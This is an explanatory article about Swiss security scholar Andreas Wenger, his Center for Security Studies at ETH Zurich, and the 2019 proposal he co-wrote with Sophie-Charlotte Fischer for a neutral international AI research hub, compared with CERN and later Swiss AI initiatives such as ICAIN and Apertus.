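# Andreas Wenger and the Proposal for a Politically Neutral International AI Research Hub

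## Who is Andreas Wenger?

Andreas Wenger is a Swiss security scholar. In March 2019, he and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer proposed a politically neutral international hub for basic research on artificial intelligence (AI), with Switzerland as a possible host. He is professor of international and Swiss security policy at ETH Zurich, the federal institute of technology. Since 2002 he has also directed its Center for Security Studies (CSS), an institute for research, teaching and policy advice on Swiss and international security. He studies how states deal with dangerous technologies and with each other. He began with nuclear weapons and the Cold War and came to AI late, from international politics rather than computer science.

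Swiss neutrality is the country's standing commitment to stay out of wars between other states, and the foreign policy its governments have built on that commitment. It mainly concerns armies and alliances. Switzerland can still condemn an invasion or join sanctions while remaining neutral, and Swiss politicians repeatedly argue about how far it should go.

Kurt Spillmann founded the centre in 1986, and in the 1990s it was called the Center for Security Studies and Conflict Research. Wenger was writing for it by September 1995. Dodis, the database of Swiss diplomatic documents, lists a report he wrote that month on a conference about the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which the centre had run with the Swiss foreign ministry. He became Spillmann's deputy in 1996, according to the editors' note in Spillmann and Wenger's *Towards the 21st Century*, a volume on security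 policy after the Cold War. He already held his professorship while deputy, according to the corresponding note in Krause and Wenger's *Nuclear Weapons into the 21st Century*. He became director in 2002.

### The Cold War histories

In *Living with Peril* (1997), Wenger asked how the administrations of Dwight Eisenhower and John F. Kennedy adapted to a Soviet nuclear force that could destroy the United States and against which no effective defence existed. Under these two presidents the United States went from massive nuclear superiority to a position in which each side seemed able to ruin the other. Wenger drew heavily on archives and argued that these were the decisive years of the nuclear era. Strategists went on producing theories of how to use nuclear weapons, but the destruction that any use would bring opened a gap between the theory and what a president could actually do, and policy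 turned towards avoiding war. Richard Ullman of Princeton thought the book about as close to an authoritative account as historians were likely to get. (That judgement comes from a set of extracts meant to sell the book, so nobody should expect to find the objections there.)

Three years later Wenger and the historian Jeremi Suri took up détente, the easing of tension between the two Cold War blocs in the 1960s and 1970s. In *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, Wenger and Suri (2000) accepted that nuclear stalemate made the first détente possible, between 1957 and 1963, but argued that the same stalemate later undid it. The usual explanation had been that détente followed because each superpower could annihilate the other and both therefore preferred the status quo.

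They argue that the prospect of global suicide made people want change, and that this wish spread well beyond Washington and Moscow, to discontented allies such as Charles de Gaulle and Mao Zedong and to dissidents in both blocs. But large and roughly balanced nuclear arsenals also entrenched the military institutions and front lines that would have had to change. They see the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, as the turning point. Governments kept relying on nuclear weapons as symbols of power, and diplomacy afterwards diverged from the popular demand for reform. Détente was reduced to an arrangement among elites. Conflict moved to places the great powers regarded as peripheral, especially Vietnam, and to their own universities, where students revolted in 1968. NATO, the American-led military alliance, adapted reluctantly, while the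 Soviet bloc was more rigid and suffered more as a result.

Wenger and Suri used American, French, West German and East German papers, and a meeting in February 1962 shows why they thought American files were insufficient. Henry Kissinger, who had until shortly before been a part-time consultant to Kennedy's National Security Council, met the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, who feared that the United States had too strong an "isolationist" tradition. Kissinger agreed. The German record of the meeting includes this exchange, but the American record omits it. Adenauer had told Kissinger the year before that he wanted clear Western superiority in nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that a stable balance calmed everyone down. Wenger and Suri's social argument is bolder than their diplomatic one. A memorandum can establish what Adenauer asked for, but the student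 revolts of 1968 had many causes, and how much weight to give nuclear stalemate is a matter of interpretation.

In *Crisis and Opportunity* (2004), Wenger asked how NATO survived after de Gaulle pulled France's remaining forces out of its integrated military commands in 1966 and soon afterwards travelled to Moscow. He credited both three-way talks and a review of the alliance's future tasks. In the talks, the United States, Britain and West Germany agreed on strategy, troop levels, cost sharing and nuclear consultation, and the other members endorsed the result. The review, the Harmel exercise of 1967, then gave NATO a political purpose again, making peace with the East as well as deterring it. By 1968 NATO was in effect two alliances, a military one of fourteen members that was less hierarchical than before and a political one of fifteen that still included France. Détente, which had been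 a bargain between two superpowers in 1963, could now become a European process with many parties.

In *Transforming NATO in the Cold War*, Wenger, Nuenlist and Locher widened the question to the whole decade and to the alliance's political side, which earlier historians had neglected in favour of its strategy and forces. They and their contributors could use NATO's archives, open since 1999, as well as those of the member states. The editors argue mainly that disputes within the West mattered as much as the conflict with the East, and that small allies sometimes led large ones in those disputes. Anna Locher's chapter follows Canada and Belgium, which started the debate about NATO's future well before France withdrew from its military command. Andrew Priest describes how the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, suggested in May 1965 that a select committee of defence ministers discuss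 nuclear problems. The smaller allies successfully objected to limiting the group to three members.

This part of Wenger's historical work is closest to the 2019 proposal, since it is about an institution through which small states influenced great powers. But Belgium and Canada had that influence inside an alliance, with a common adversary and an American guarantee. A neutral research hub would have neither, and would have to give the great powers some other reason to listen.

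Wenger's later books include *Deterrence by Denial*, with Wilner, and *Cyber Security Politics*, with Dunn Cavelty. He has also kept up the Center for Security Studies' older interest in ending wars. The centre's list of *Monographs* includes *Ceasefires*, a 2025 volume on stopping violence and negotiating peace that he edited with three others.

### The Center for Security Studies

CSS belongs to ETH Zurich's department of humanities, social and political sciences. It has a staff of 50, according to *Professor of International and Swiss Security Policy and Politics* (2025), ETH Zurich's advertisement for Wenger's successor. They do academic research, teach in the university's bachelor's and master's programmes, and run a think tank that writes for officials, politicians and the public. The think tank's series of short policy briefs, published since 2006, comes out in German, French and English.

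Much of the centre's research concerns weapons and the technologies behind them. Its entry on nonproliferation.eu, *Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zürich*, lists specialists in nuclear arms control, in military drones, and in how states copy one another's advanced weapons. Another specialist listed there, Sophie Reiners, works on dual-use research in chemistry and the life sciences. Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military uses, so a government cannot ban or restrict the dangerous use without affecting the harmless one. A method for making a new medicine, for example, may also help someone make a poison. Reiners helps to organise a workshop, held every two years with the Spiez Laboratory, where experts review new science and discuss how it could affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. AI raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the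 software that sorts medical images is similar to the software that identifies military targets.

CSS differs from an advocacy group, although both publish briefs and want ministers to read them. An advocacy group starts from a goal, such as a ban on a class of weapons, and measures its work by whether governments move towards that goal. CSS recruits on research records, trains students, and takes on questions that a ministry cannot yet answer. A typical product is *Die internationale Zusammenarbeit der Schweiz im Rüstungsbereich* (Dossi, 2024), on Swiss cooperation with other countries in armaments, which the federal armaments office carries on its website. In it, Amos Dossi, a senior researcher at CSS, set out the government's choices. He began from the point that Switzerland has not settled how much it will want or need from foreign arms suppliers, and observed that its options will depend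 heavily on what it can offer. The distinction is not sharp, though, because CSS also makes recommendations, and the hub proposal is one.

The centre describes its work as independent. It also receives money from the Swiss defence ministry, its formal partner since 2004, and has had a similar partnership with the foreign ministry since 2012. In November 2014 the Swiss government asked parliament for a credit of CHF 15.4 million to continue the defence ministry's support for CSS and to pay for some of the ministry's own cooperation projects. The credit covered 2016 to 2019, the period in which Fischer and Wenger published their proposal. It averaged CHF 3.85 million a year, only part of which was for CSS.

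Schubiger (2024) traces the funding request through parliament in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, a University of Bern chronicle of Swiss politics. The government presented the sum as slightly lower than before, but by Schubiger's account of the debate the cut was CHF 2 million a year, which would be about a third. Members of the lower house's security committee worried that the savings would fall on the centre's cyber work, and the defence minister, Ueli Maurer, replied that a separate cyber strategy would cover that. Both chambers approved the credit unanimously, in March and June 2015. The centre therefore faced little political opposition, but the government could still cut its budget. The government justified the funding by saying that CSS carries out research, training and public discussion on the ministry's behalf.

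People also move between the centre and the ministries. Daniel Möckli, who heads the think tank, was head of policy planning at the foreign ministry from 2021 to 2024 and had earlier advised a foreign minister, according to Swiss Re's profile *Daniel Möckli*. Benno Zogg led the CSS team on Swiss and Euro-Atlantic security and left for the defence ministry in December 2022, according to his profile at foraus, a Swiss foreign policy think tank. These ties mean that Wenger knows the officials who would have to act on his suggestion to base an international institution in Switzerland, but also that he makes it from inside the Swiss policy world. A reader in Washington or Beijing might discount it a little for that reason. The ties are public, however, and don't amount to government control over what CSS researchers, who are employed by ETH Zurich, write.

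Wenger is due to hand over as director of CSS at the end of 2028. ETH Zurich advertised for a successor in March 2025, asking for a scholar of international security who had a real interest in Swiss policymaking and was fluent in English and German. On 5 March 2026, the ETH Board announced in *19 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2026) that it had appointed Annette Idler, then an associate professor at Oxford, as full professor of global security and as director of CSS from 2029. Idler studies armed conflict, the global illicit economy, the transition from war to peace, and how local conflicts interact with shifts in world power. Her title omits the word "Swiss", which was in the advertised chair's title, "International and Swiss Security Policy and Politics". This may be only a change of label, since the board still describes CSS as a centre for Swiss and international security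 policy.

### Sophie-Charlotte Fischer

Fischer is listed first on both of the AI papers she wrote with Wenger, and the ideas in them are as much hers as his. She did her doctoral research at CSS, on the intersection of technology development, security policy and political economy. A profile from that period by Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, also lists her as a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI, which was then at the University of Oxford and studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. That affiliation gave the pair a link to AI policy specialists, which Wenger's own career does not provide.

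Her earlier posts were mostly in diplomacy and defence. She worked with the Asia-Pacific office of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs and with the NATO Defense College, and gained experience at the German foreign ministry and the German Institute for Human Rights. She has a bachelor's in liberal arts and sciences from University College Maastricht and a master's in international security from Sciences Po in Paris.

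Given that background, it is not surprising that Fischer and Wenger framed AI research as a problem for science diplomacy. The term covers scientific cooperation that builds working relations between states, as when physicists from hostile countries share a laboratory. It also covers the diplomacy that makes such cooperation possible, as when officials negotiate the laboratory's budget, legal status and visas. Fischer and Wenger knew this second kind of work best.

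## What is the neutral AI research hub that Fischer and Wenger proposed?

The hub would be an international laboratory for basic AI research, which seeks general knowledge rather than a particular product. Fischer and Wenger (2019) published the idea in Policy Perspectives, a CSS series of short papers. The laboratory would be politically neutral, include disciplines beyond computer science, and commit itself to the "responsible, inclusive, and peaceful" development and use of AI. Fischer and Wenger proposed it as one part of a wider system for governing AI, and deliberately left some of it sketchy because they wanted to start a public debate about the hub's design.

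Participants at the AI for Good Summit, a UN conference, and in discussions at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had already suggested an international research platform. The psychologist Gary Marcus had called for a "CERN for AI" with global sharing of results, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). Fischer and Wenger did not claim to have invented the idea, but they outlined how such a body might work and argued for putting it in Switzerland.

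ETH Zurich also published a shorter version, which Diplomatic Courier reprinted with permission on 18 June 2019. It includes the same four functions and most of the case for Switzerland, but it has no section on governance and doesn't mention CERN.

### The problem it was meant to solve

Fischer and Wenger start with the advantages that large technology companies have in AI research. More computing power, more data and better algorithms had produced about 15 years of rapid progress in AI, and these companies, especially in the United States and China, had most of the resources needed for further progress. They could also offer researchers high salaries, flexible conditions and interesting problems. Universities and smaller firms found it increasingly hard to compete.

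Governments, meanwhile, had begun to treat AI as a strategic resource. Because AI has both civilian and military uses, they expected it to shift the balance of economic and military power. They funded research and training, formed partnerships with technology companies, and tried to keep AI from competitors by restricting some foreign investment and considering limits on exports. Fischer and Wenger note that people dispute whether such measures work. A country with little AI industry then risks depending on a few companies for the technology and on foreign governments for permission to obtain it.

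They also feared a "race to the bottom" on safety. Suppose two developers each plan six months of testing, and both believe that whoever deploys first will keep the market, or a military lead. Each has a reason to cut the testing to four months, and then to two, because the other might. This can happen even if they are wrong about the advantage of going first. Immature systems then go into use and cause accidents and unintended social harm. In the shorter version, Fischer and Wenger add that machine learning systems still lacked robustness, which made unforeseen accidents more likely.

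This diagnosis combines two problems, unequal access and unsafe haste. A shared laboratory addresses unequal access much more directly, because it would give smaller countries expertise and equipment they could not afford alone. It would not give a leading company any obvious reason to test for longer. To reduce haste, Fischer and Wenger rely on indirect effects. Founding the hub would signal that the course of AI is still open and that one country's gain need not be another's loss, and the hub's researchers would help write norms. These effects could help, but they would be slow, and there is little time in a race.

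### Why science diplomacy?

Fischer and Wenger argued that science is a good place to build personal and institutional ties across political divides, because scientists from rival countries share methods and standards of evidence and cooperate to get results. They cited CERN and the International Space Station as precedents. They also thought AI was unusually suitable because its researchers already worked across borders, posted their results online for anyone to use, and harshly criticised governments that tried to limit this exchange.

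That openness makes the plan conceivable, since a hub can only pool what researchers are willing and allowed to share. Anyone can read a published method, but a company may own the computers and datasets needed to use it at scale, as Fischer and Wenger's own diagnosis implies.

German and Israeli scientists first worked together through CERN, which was also one of the few open channels between East and West during the Cold War, according to Science Business' *Switzerland and the UK play an important role in scientific projects*. Diplomacy was never formally part of CERN's role, the same article notes. Physicists wanted an accelerator, and the political contact was a by-product. CERN is therefore good evidence that a laboratory scientists badly want can improve relations between countries, but weaker evidence that governments can found one for that purpose.

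Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025), a critical essay on the use of CERN's story in European politics, disputes the claim that CERN began the European Union's science diplomacy. CERN had a different and larger membership than the European Communities, the EU's forerunners, and the two did not cooperate at all during the Cold War. Fischer and Wenger claim only that CERN helped international cooperation, which the essay does not dispute.

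### What would the hub do?

The hub would mainly do basic research, good enough to compete with the best laboratories in the world. Most recent advances had come from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on a great deal of data. Fischer and Wenger wanted the hub to study other approaches as well and to involve neighbouring fields such as neuroscience. A broad programme would also have a practical advantage that they do not mention, since a public laboratory may find it easier to be original than to outspend a technology company on deep learning.

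The hub would also study the risks of AI and help to manage them. Fischer and Wenger's examples are technical safety and the transparency of algorithmic decisions, such as whether a person can find out why a system refused them a loan. They wanted researchers from the humanities and social sciences to take part, since an engineer can measure how often a system is wrong but cannot settle who should bear the harm from its mistakes. The word "manage" is vague, but the hub would have no power to inspect a company's system or stop its release, so in practice it could manage risks only by producing knowledge and advice.

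The hub would also have only an advisory role in setting norms. Its researchers would help develop norms and best practices for using AI, and would take part in international negotiations as consultants. Fischer and Wenger hoped this would keep a few powerful actors from writing the rules alone. An advisory role makes the hub easier for governments to accept, because joining would commit them to very little, but it also lets them ignore the hub's advice.

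Finally, the hub would train master's and doctoral students, who would spend part of their studies there and take what they learned to later employers. If many of them joined the large companies, they would spread the hub's standards where those standards matter most, but public money would also be training staff for the firms whose dominance worried Fischer and Wenger.

Fischer and Wenger also suggested, more tentatively, that researchers could build applications that serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets on matters such as poverty, health and the environment. Their other tentative suggestion was that the hub could open branches for particular projects in other parts of the world, where local experts and the groups affected would help design the tools. The branches would partly address a weakness of the central plan, which might otherwise draw talented people from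 poorer countries to an expensive Swiss city.

### Membership, money and the UN

Any state could in principle join the hub. Fischer and Wenger expected a "coalition of the willing" to begin the work, and thought it vital that these like-minded founders come from several regions. Otherwise the hub might look like one region's attempt to become more competitive, and other countries would stay away.

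Members would share the hub's results and research infrastructure. They would pay according to their economic resources and could contribute in kind, for example with equipment or staff, so that poorer states could afford to join.

CERN works roughly like this. Under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member's share depends on its average net national income over the latest three years with available figures. A country with a tenth of the members' combined income therefore pays about a tenth of the budget, before any adjustments. The table applies three shares from CERN's list of 2026 contributions to an imaginary hub with the same 25 members that costs CHF 100 million a year.

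| Member state | Share | Payment to CERN in 2026 | Payment to the imaginary hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.44% | CHF 251.9 million | CHF 20.4 million |
| Switzerland | 3.77% | CHF 46.5 million | CHF 3.8 million |
| Estonia | 0.17% | CHF 2.1 million | CHF 0.17 million |

Fischer and Wenger propose no voting rule for the hub, though the choice matters greatly to their aims. If votes were weighted by financial contribution, the largest economies would control a body meant to stop a few powerful actors from dominating AI. CERN gives each member state one vote in its council, even though Germany pays about 121 times as much as Estonia. Under that rule, the United States and China would, if they joined the hub, pay far more than any other member and could still lose every decision. CERN's convention allows the council to cap the share that any one member must pay towards a programme, and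 the hub would probably need a similar cap because its members would be so unequal.

Fischer and Wenger suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as one possible model for the hub's link to the UN. The agency promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Like the agency, the hub would be autonomous but have a cooperation agreement with the UN, and it would report regularly to the General Assembly and Security Council. The IAEA itself reports to the General Assembly every year but to the Security Council only "when appropriate", on breaches of nuclear safeguards and on matters of international peace and security, according to its publication *The "Atoms for Peace" Agency*. Those reports matter because the agency has inspectors and states have obligations they can break. The hub would have neither, so it's unclear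 what it would regularly report to the Security Council.

### Why Switzerland?

Fischer and Wenger's case for Switzerland is partly political. The country is neutral and stable, hosts UN institutions, and has experience of negotiations that include companies and civil society as well as governments. They thought its position outside the European Union could help the hub bring in members from several regions from the start. (The same status may limit Switzerland's part in the EU's own plans, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*.) They also cited scientific and economic strengths, including ETH Zurich and its sister institute EPFL in Lausanne, start-ups, large technology companies, and a standard of living that might tempt researchers away from Silicon Valley.

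Fischer and Wenger also list what Switzerland would gain, including prestige, a say in global AI norms, and closer ties between its officials, researchers and industry. This is a sensible way to persuade the Swiss government, but it will not persuade foreign governments, and they don't compare Switzerland with any other host. Vienna would have been the obvious comparison because it hosts the IAEA and Austria is also neutral, though it belongs to the EU.

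Fischer and Wenger's most distinctive argument draws on the history of CERN. They write that Switzerland made a special effort to ensure that the laboratory did only civilian research. The historian Bruno Strasser reconstructed that effort from Swiss government archives in *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe* (2009), and his account largely supports their claim. Before an intergovernmental conference on the laboratory in December 1951, some Swiss physicists feared that military sponsors would choose its goals and restrict what they could publish. In response, the government made it a non-negotiable condition that the organisation be open to all European nations, including the communist East, keep nothing secret, and pursue only scientific and civilian aims.

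French and Italian delegates said informally that only Western Europeans should join CERN, while Britain wanted to let in the Commonwealth and the United States. The Swiss foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, was so worried about CERN becoming "a new organization of the Western bloc" that he was prepared to give up hosting it. In the end, the convention excluded work for military requirements, and the laboratory went to Geneva.

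Switzerland kept the laboratory civilian out of self-interest rather than pacifism. It had its own programme to develop an atomic bomb at the time, and it objected to military research only when other countries were involved, because that would have breached its neutrality. It also needed to look independent, having just given in to American pressure to limit its exports to Eastern Europe. These motives do not weaken Fischer and Wenger's argument much, since a host that keeps a laboratory civilian out of self-interest is arguably more reliable than one that does so out of goodwill.

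The physicists had made Switzerland's task easier, though, by choosing to build a particle accelerator. A nuclear reactor would have produced plutonium and tied the laboratory much more closely to weapons. An equivalent choice is hard to see in AI, because civilian and military software have so much in common.

### Can a club of like-minded states be neutral?

Fischer and Wenger want the hub to be neutral but expect like-minded states to found it. To resolve this apparent conflict, they propose choosing founders from several regions and keeping membership open. This addresses the suspicion that the hub serves one region, such as Europe, but does less to address the suspicion that it serves the American side. Switzerland, Canada and Japan are in three different regions, yet a Chinese official might still see them as one camp.

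CERN's founders faced the same difficulty. Strasser explains that Swiss neutrality required only that Eastern European states be eligible to join. Any country could therefore apply, but any existing member could veto the application. The founding members were eleven Western European countries and non-aligned Yugoslavia. Strasser quotes the historian John Krige's verdict that the arrangement "preserved the appearance of openness while masking the reality of exclusivity".

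Under that precedent, the hub could start among like-minded states and still be compatible with Swiss neutrality. But whether Beijing or Washington would believe the hub was neutral would depend on rules that Fischer and Wenger did not write. A CERN-style veto over new members would let one founder keep China out permanently, but without it, states might hesitate to fund a laboratory that a rival could join the following year. A neutral hub would also need a rule like the one in CERN's convention that forbids staff to take instructions from any government.

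An open institution can also become less open over time. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) criticises CERN for letting its cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes lapse in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. Fischer had become more guarded by early 2023. According to Swissinfo's *A ‘neutral’ hub for artificial intelligence in the Swiss Alps*, she still thought Switzerland a credible host but said that growing competition had made cooperation on AI harder.

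### Who gets the results, and for what?

Fischer and Wenger say AI should be cultivated as a "global good", yet they would make the hub's results available "to member states as a collective good". CERN's convention goes further and requires the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available. The reference to member states may be loose wording, since Fischer and Wenger never say that the hub would withhold anything from outsiders, and they praise the open culture of AI research. They also partly close the gap by letting every state join and keeping the cost low for poor ones. If every state joined, a benefit for members would be a global one.

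Until then, the hub has to choose between publishing all its results and keeping them for members. If it publishes everything, a government can use the results without paying, and the only reasons left to join are the shared equipment, the training and a voice in the programme. Keeping results for members would create another group of countries with privileged access to AI, which Fischer and Wenger set out to prevent. CERN can publish its results because physicists come for the accelerator itself, and a hub with excellent equipment could do the same.

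Military use makes the choice harder because Fischer and Wenger commit the hub to peaceful purposes and call AI a dual-use technology, but give no rule for results that have both civilian and military uses. CERN's practice shows how much work such a rule takes. In Altmann and colleagues, John Ellis of King's College London recalls a promising visit to a possible partner that ended early once the hosts revealed that they worked on military lasers. CERN also dropped an institute after checks showed that it worked on ballistic missiles. Where an institute does both civilian and military research, CERN cooperates only with the civilian groups, and only if a fence separates them from the others. Ellis concedes that it is still difficult to monitor every visiting scientist.

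These rules govern who takes part. They work for CERN because little of what it publishes about fundamental particles is directly useful to an army. CERN must also publish its results, which prevents anyone from running a secret weapons project there. An AI hub could copy all of this, but a defence ministry could still download its best algorithms. The hub would need someone to decide which results are too dangerous to release, and that person would also have to decide what to withhold from some member states.

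### How much would it cost?

Fischer and Wenger give no budget or estimate of the compute the hub would need. They say only that members would share infrastructure on a level that no single member could provide. The omission is understandable in a short paper meant to open a debate. But by their own account, companies lead in AI because they have the computers, data and money, so whether the hub could perform its main function depends on the missing figures.

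CERN could attract physicists because it offered them a machine that their own countries could not build. The best AI researchers in 2019 already had access to such machines through their employers. A hub with modest equipment could still do useful work on risks, norms, training and approaches to AI that need less computing power. But to be "globally competitive" in deep learning as well, it would have had to match the largest companies' annual spending with money from governments that had not yet agreed to join.

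## How does the hub differ from a "CERN for AI", and has anything like it been built?

"CERN for AI" is a loose label for plans to pool public money, researchers and computing power in one AI institution. Some supporters want Europe to catch up with the United States and China, and others want a laboratory whose results belong to everyone. Fischer and Wenger wanted their hub to get rival states to work together, which is the main purpose of few other plans. Nobody has built the hub, but Switzerland has since set up several smaller projects that do some of the work they proposed for it.

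### Plans to compete and plans to cooperate

Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in Geneva in 2017 because he thought AI researchers were working in the wrong kinds of institution. Hill reports in *Why we need a CERN for AI* that Marcus considered the field overhyped. He thought university groups were too small for the hardest problems, and that company groups had the money but spent it on narrow commercial ones. His argument is about scientific progress and doesn't depend on rivalry between states.

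CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, wanted Europe to compete. In a memo responding to The Economist, it called for swift action to make the continent a driving force in AI, with support for every branch of the field, including automated reasoning and robotics. It warned that a loose network of existing groups would not be enough. By February 2020 the European Commission was considering a "lighthouse centre", on the grounds that no European laboratory had the scale to compete with the leading ones. Scientists disagreed about the idea, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020), and some doubted a single organisation could tackle all of AI's challenges. The same doubt applies to Fischer and Wenger's hub, since they gave it basic research, risk, norms and training.

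In *CERN for AI*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations asks the EU for €35 billion over three years. It wants Europe to have enough compute to build its own frontier models, meaning models as capable as the best in the world. The institution would have one site for staff and one to five separate computing centres. Its core mission would be to make AI trustworthy, which the think tank regards as an unsolved scientific problem, but the think tank also expects economic growth, strategic autonomy and better defences against cyberwarfare.

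The plan works out at almost €12 billion a year, about nine times what CERN's member states together pay in 2026. If the hub, which is meant to be globally competitive, cost that much and Switzerland paid the same share as it does at CERN, Switzerland would pay around €440 million a year.

Seven months after the hub paper, Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn (2019) proposed a cheaper idea in *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, published by foraus. They wanted a UN panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published research and does none of its own. Any state could join, and Geneva would be a natural home. Each country would have one vote, and reports would need a qualified majority rather than unanimity, so that a few minor countries couldn't block findings they disliked.

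Kohler and his co-authors advised against original research at the panel, since a body with so many members might be too slow and political to do it well. That is a serious objection to the hub, which was supposed to be open to every state and also among the best laboratories in the world. Their solution was to separate the two jobs. The panel would assess the evidence, and the UN would look into a leaner research organisation alongside it. (The UN General Assembly did create a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty members assess existing research.)

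| | Hub (Fischer and Wenger) | UN panel (Kohler and colleagues) | CERN for AI (Centre for Future Generations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Cooperation across political divides | Shared facts for governments | Trustworthy AI and a stronger Europe |
| Members | Any state | Any state | EU states, with like-minded partners |
| Research | Basic research, including on risks | Assessment of published work | Frontier models and ways to make them safe |
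| Budget | No figure | No figure | €35 billion over three years |
| Security | Peaceful purposes, but no rule for dual-use results | Few secrets to protect | Open where responsible, secure where necessary |

Governments pay more readily for their own advantage than for a common good, so the EU plan is more likely to be funded. It would also add another competitor to the race that Fischer and Wenger wanted to slow down. The think tank answers that Europe needs its own laboratory because it cannot rely on foreign companies or regulation to make AI safe.

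The foraus paper also contains the clearest documented evidence of the hub proposal's influence. An endnote cites Fischer and Wenger for the idea of a global AI laboratory, and the acknowledgements thank Fischer for her comments. Kohler had been a research assistant at CSS, so the idea had reached someone who already had ties to the center behind it.

### What Switzerland has built

In *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) describes the country as a global hub for AI, meaning a cluster of Swiss universities, supercomputers and international organisations. Fischer and Wenger used "hub" to mean one laboratory with member states.

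The official project most like Fischer and Wenger's proposed hub is the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which seven founders launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. The founders were the Swiss foreign ministry, ETH Zurich, EPFL, the Swiss national supercomputing centre (CSCS), its Finnish counterpart CSC, the European research network ELLIS, and Data Science Africa, which trains data scientists across Africa. Together they could offer time on two large supercomputers, Alps in Switzerland and LUMI in Finland. Researchers apply with a project and receive only the resources they cannot get elsewhere. According to ETH Zurich (2024), the results must be public, and both the AI models and their training data must be transparent. ICAIN's founders thus chose to give the results to everyone, while Fischer and Wenger had left open who would receive them.

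Ciira wa Maina, a Kenyan data scientist, led the first pilot project. His team ran GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, on Alps and compared its forecasts with measurements from more than 100 African weather stations. The errors in rainfall and temperature were about twice as large as those typical for Europe. Maina suspects the cause is the training data, a global archive that misses some local African weather patterns, and wants to retrain the model on regional data next. Accurate forecasts matter to farmers because 95 percent of agriculture in sub-Saharan Africa depends on rain (Russo, 2026).

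By February 2026 ICAIN had started four other pilots. In one, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the International Committee of the Red Cross are developing language models for humanitarian work, where data about conflicts are sensitive. Another uses AI to detect plant diseases early, and the other two are educational. CSC's *The International Computation and AI Network* gives early 2025 as the target date for a fully operational network, but a year later ICAIN's work still consisted of pilots.

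ICAIN lends computers and engineers to people where they already are, whereas the hub would have gathered leading researchers in one place. It does train people, and Maina's students learned to use a machine far larger than any they had used before. It has done little work on risks and norms. It is strongest at building tools for the UN's development goals with local experts in other regions, which Fischer and Wenger suggested only tentatively. Having no American or Chinese founder spares it a lot of trouble, but also means it can't do much about the rivalry that prompted the hub proposal.

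Apertus comes closer to the hub's research function. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released this multilingual language model in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained it on Alps and published the model, its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. Governments and companies abroad can use it without joining anything. But Apertus is a Swiss project in which no foreign government has a vote, and it was well behind the best commercial models when it was released.

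ETH Zurich and EPFL also made an agreement with Stanford University in 2026. Stanford researchers had already argued for a multilateral institute in Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*. An agreement between universities can support joint research and training, but it gives governments no forum for negotiating norms, and a partnership with an American university does not include China.

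Lab42, a private laboratory in Davos, uses the rhetoric most similar to that of the hub proposal. The neuroscientist Pascal Kaufmann opened it in July 2022, and he and the town's mayor promised a neutral alternative to American and Chinese AI. Kaufmann's organisation had run its first project in Davos in 2018, before Fischer and Wenger published their proposal, so the similarity does not necessarily mean that the proposal influenced him. Swissinfo reported that the laboratory employed about a dozen researchers in early 2023 and relied on donations from cantons, the town, banks and a manufacturer. Kaufmann would not name some of the other private backers, although the laboratory advertises its independence.

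Lab42 did try to attract talent from around the world through online competitions. Its main test was the ARC challenge, a set of visual puzzles that require abstract reasoning. At the time, the best AI tools solved only 20 percent of them, and Kaufmann's team concluded that researchers needed to understand the human brain better. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored above 75 percent on a version of the test. Fischer and Wenger had also hoped that a public laboratory could explore alternatives to deep learning. That remains worth doing, but o3's result makes it harder to argue that a small team with a neglected idea would overtake the companies.

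The Swiss government's largest diplomatic effort on AI is the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, the fifth in a series of international summits on AI governance. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government chose Fabiola Gianotti, director-general of CERN from 2016 to 2025, to lead the preparations. She has experience running a laboratory that belongs to many states, but her tasks do not include founding one. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the main event will cost about CHF 6 million and sponsors will have no influence over the agenda.

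A two-day summit can help with norms but do little for research or training. The Swiss government wants partnerships that outlast the summit. IANS's *India, Switzerland look at closer ties on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Indian and Swiss participants discussed AI for science, data sharing and access to computing at a preparatory meeting in Bengaluru in the first week of December 2026. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) draws on a roundtable of 42 people and 52 substantive written submissions. Several submissions went further and proposed a permanent Geneva platform or governance body, but none of this commits Switzerland to a laboratory.

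### Could a hub get the people, models and chips?

In Diplomatic Courier's *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research*, the hub's first function was to be an attractive workplace for the world's best AI professionals. Switzerland struggles to keep the ones it trains. Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026) reports that American technology firms recruit many of the AI graduates of ETH Zurich and EPFL. Fischer and Wenger could fairly answer that they described this problem in 2019 and that it makes a well-funded public employer more necessary, but the problem also makes such an employer more expensive.

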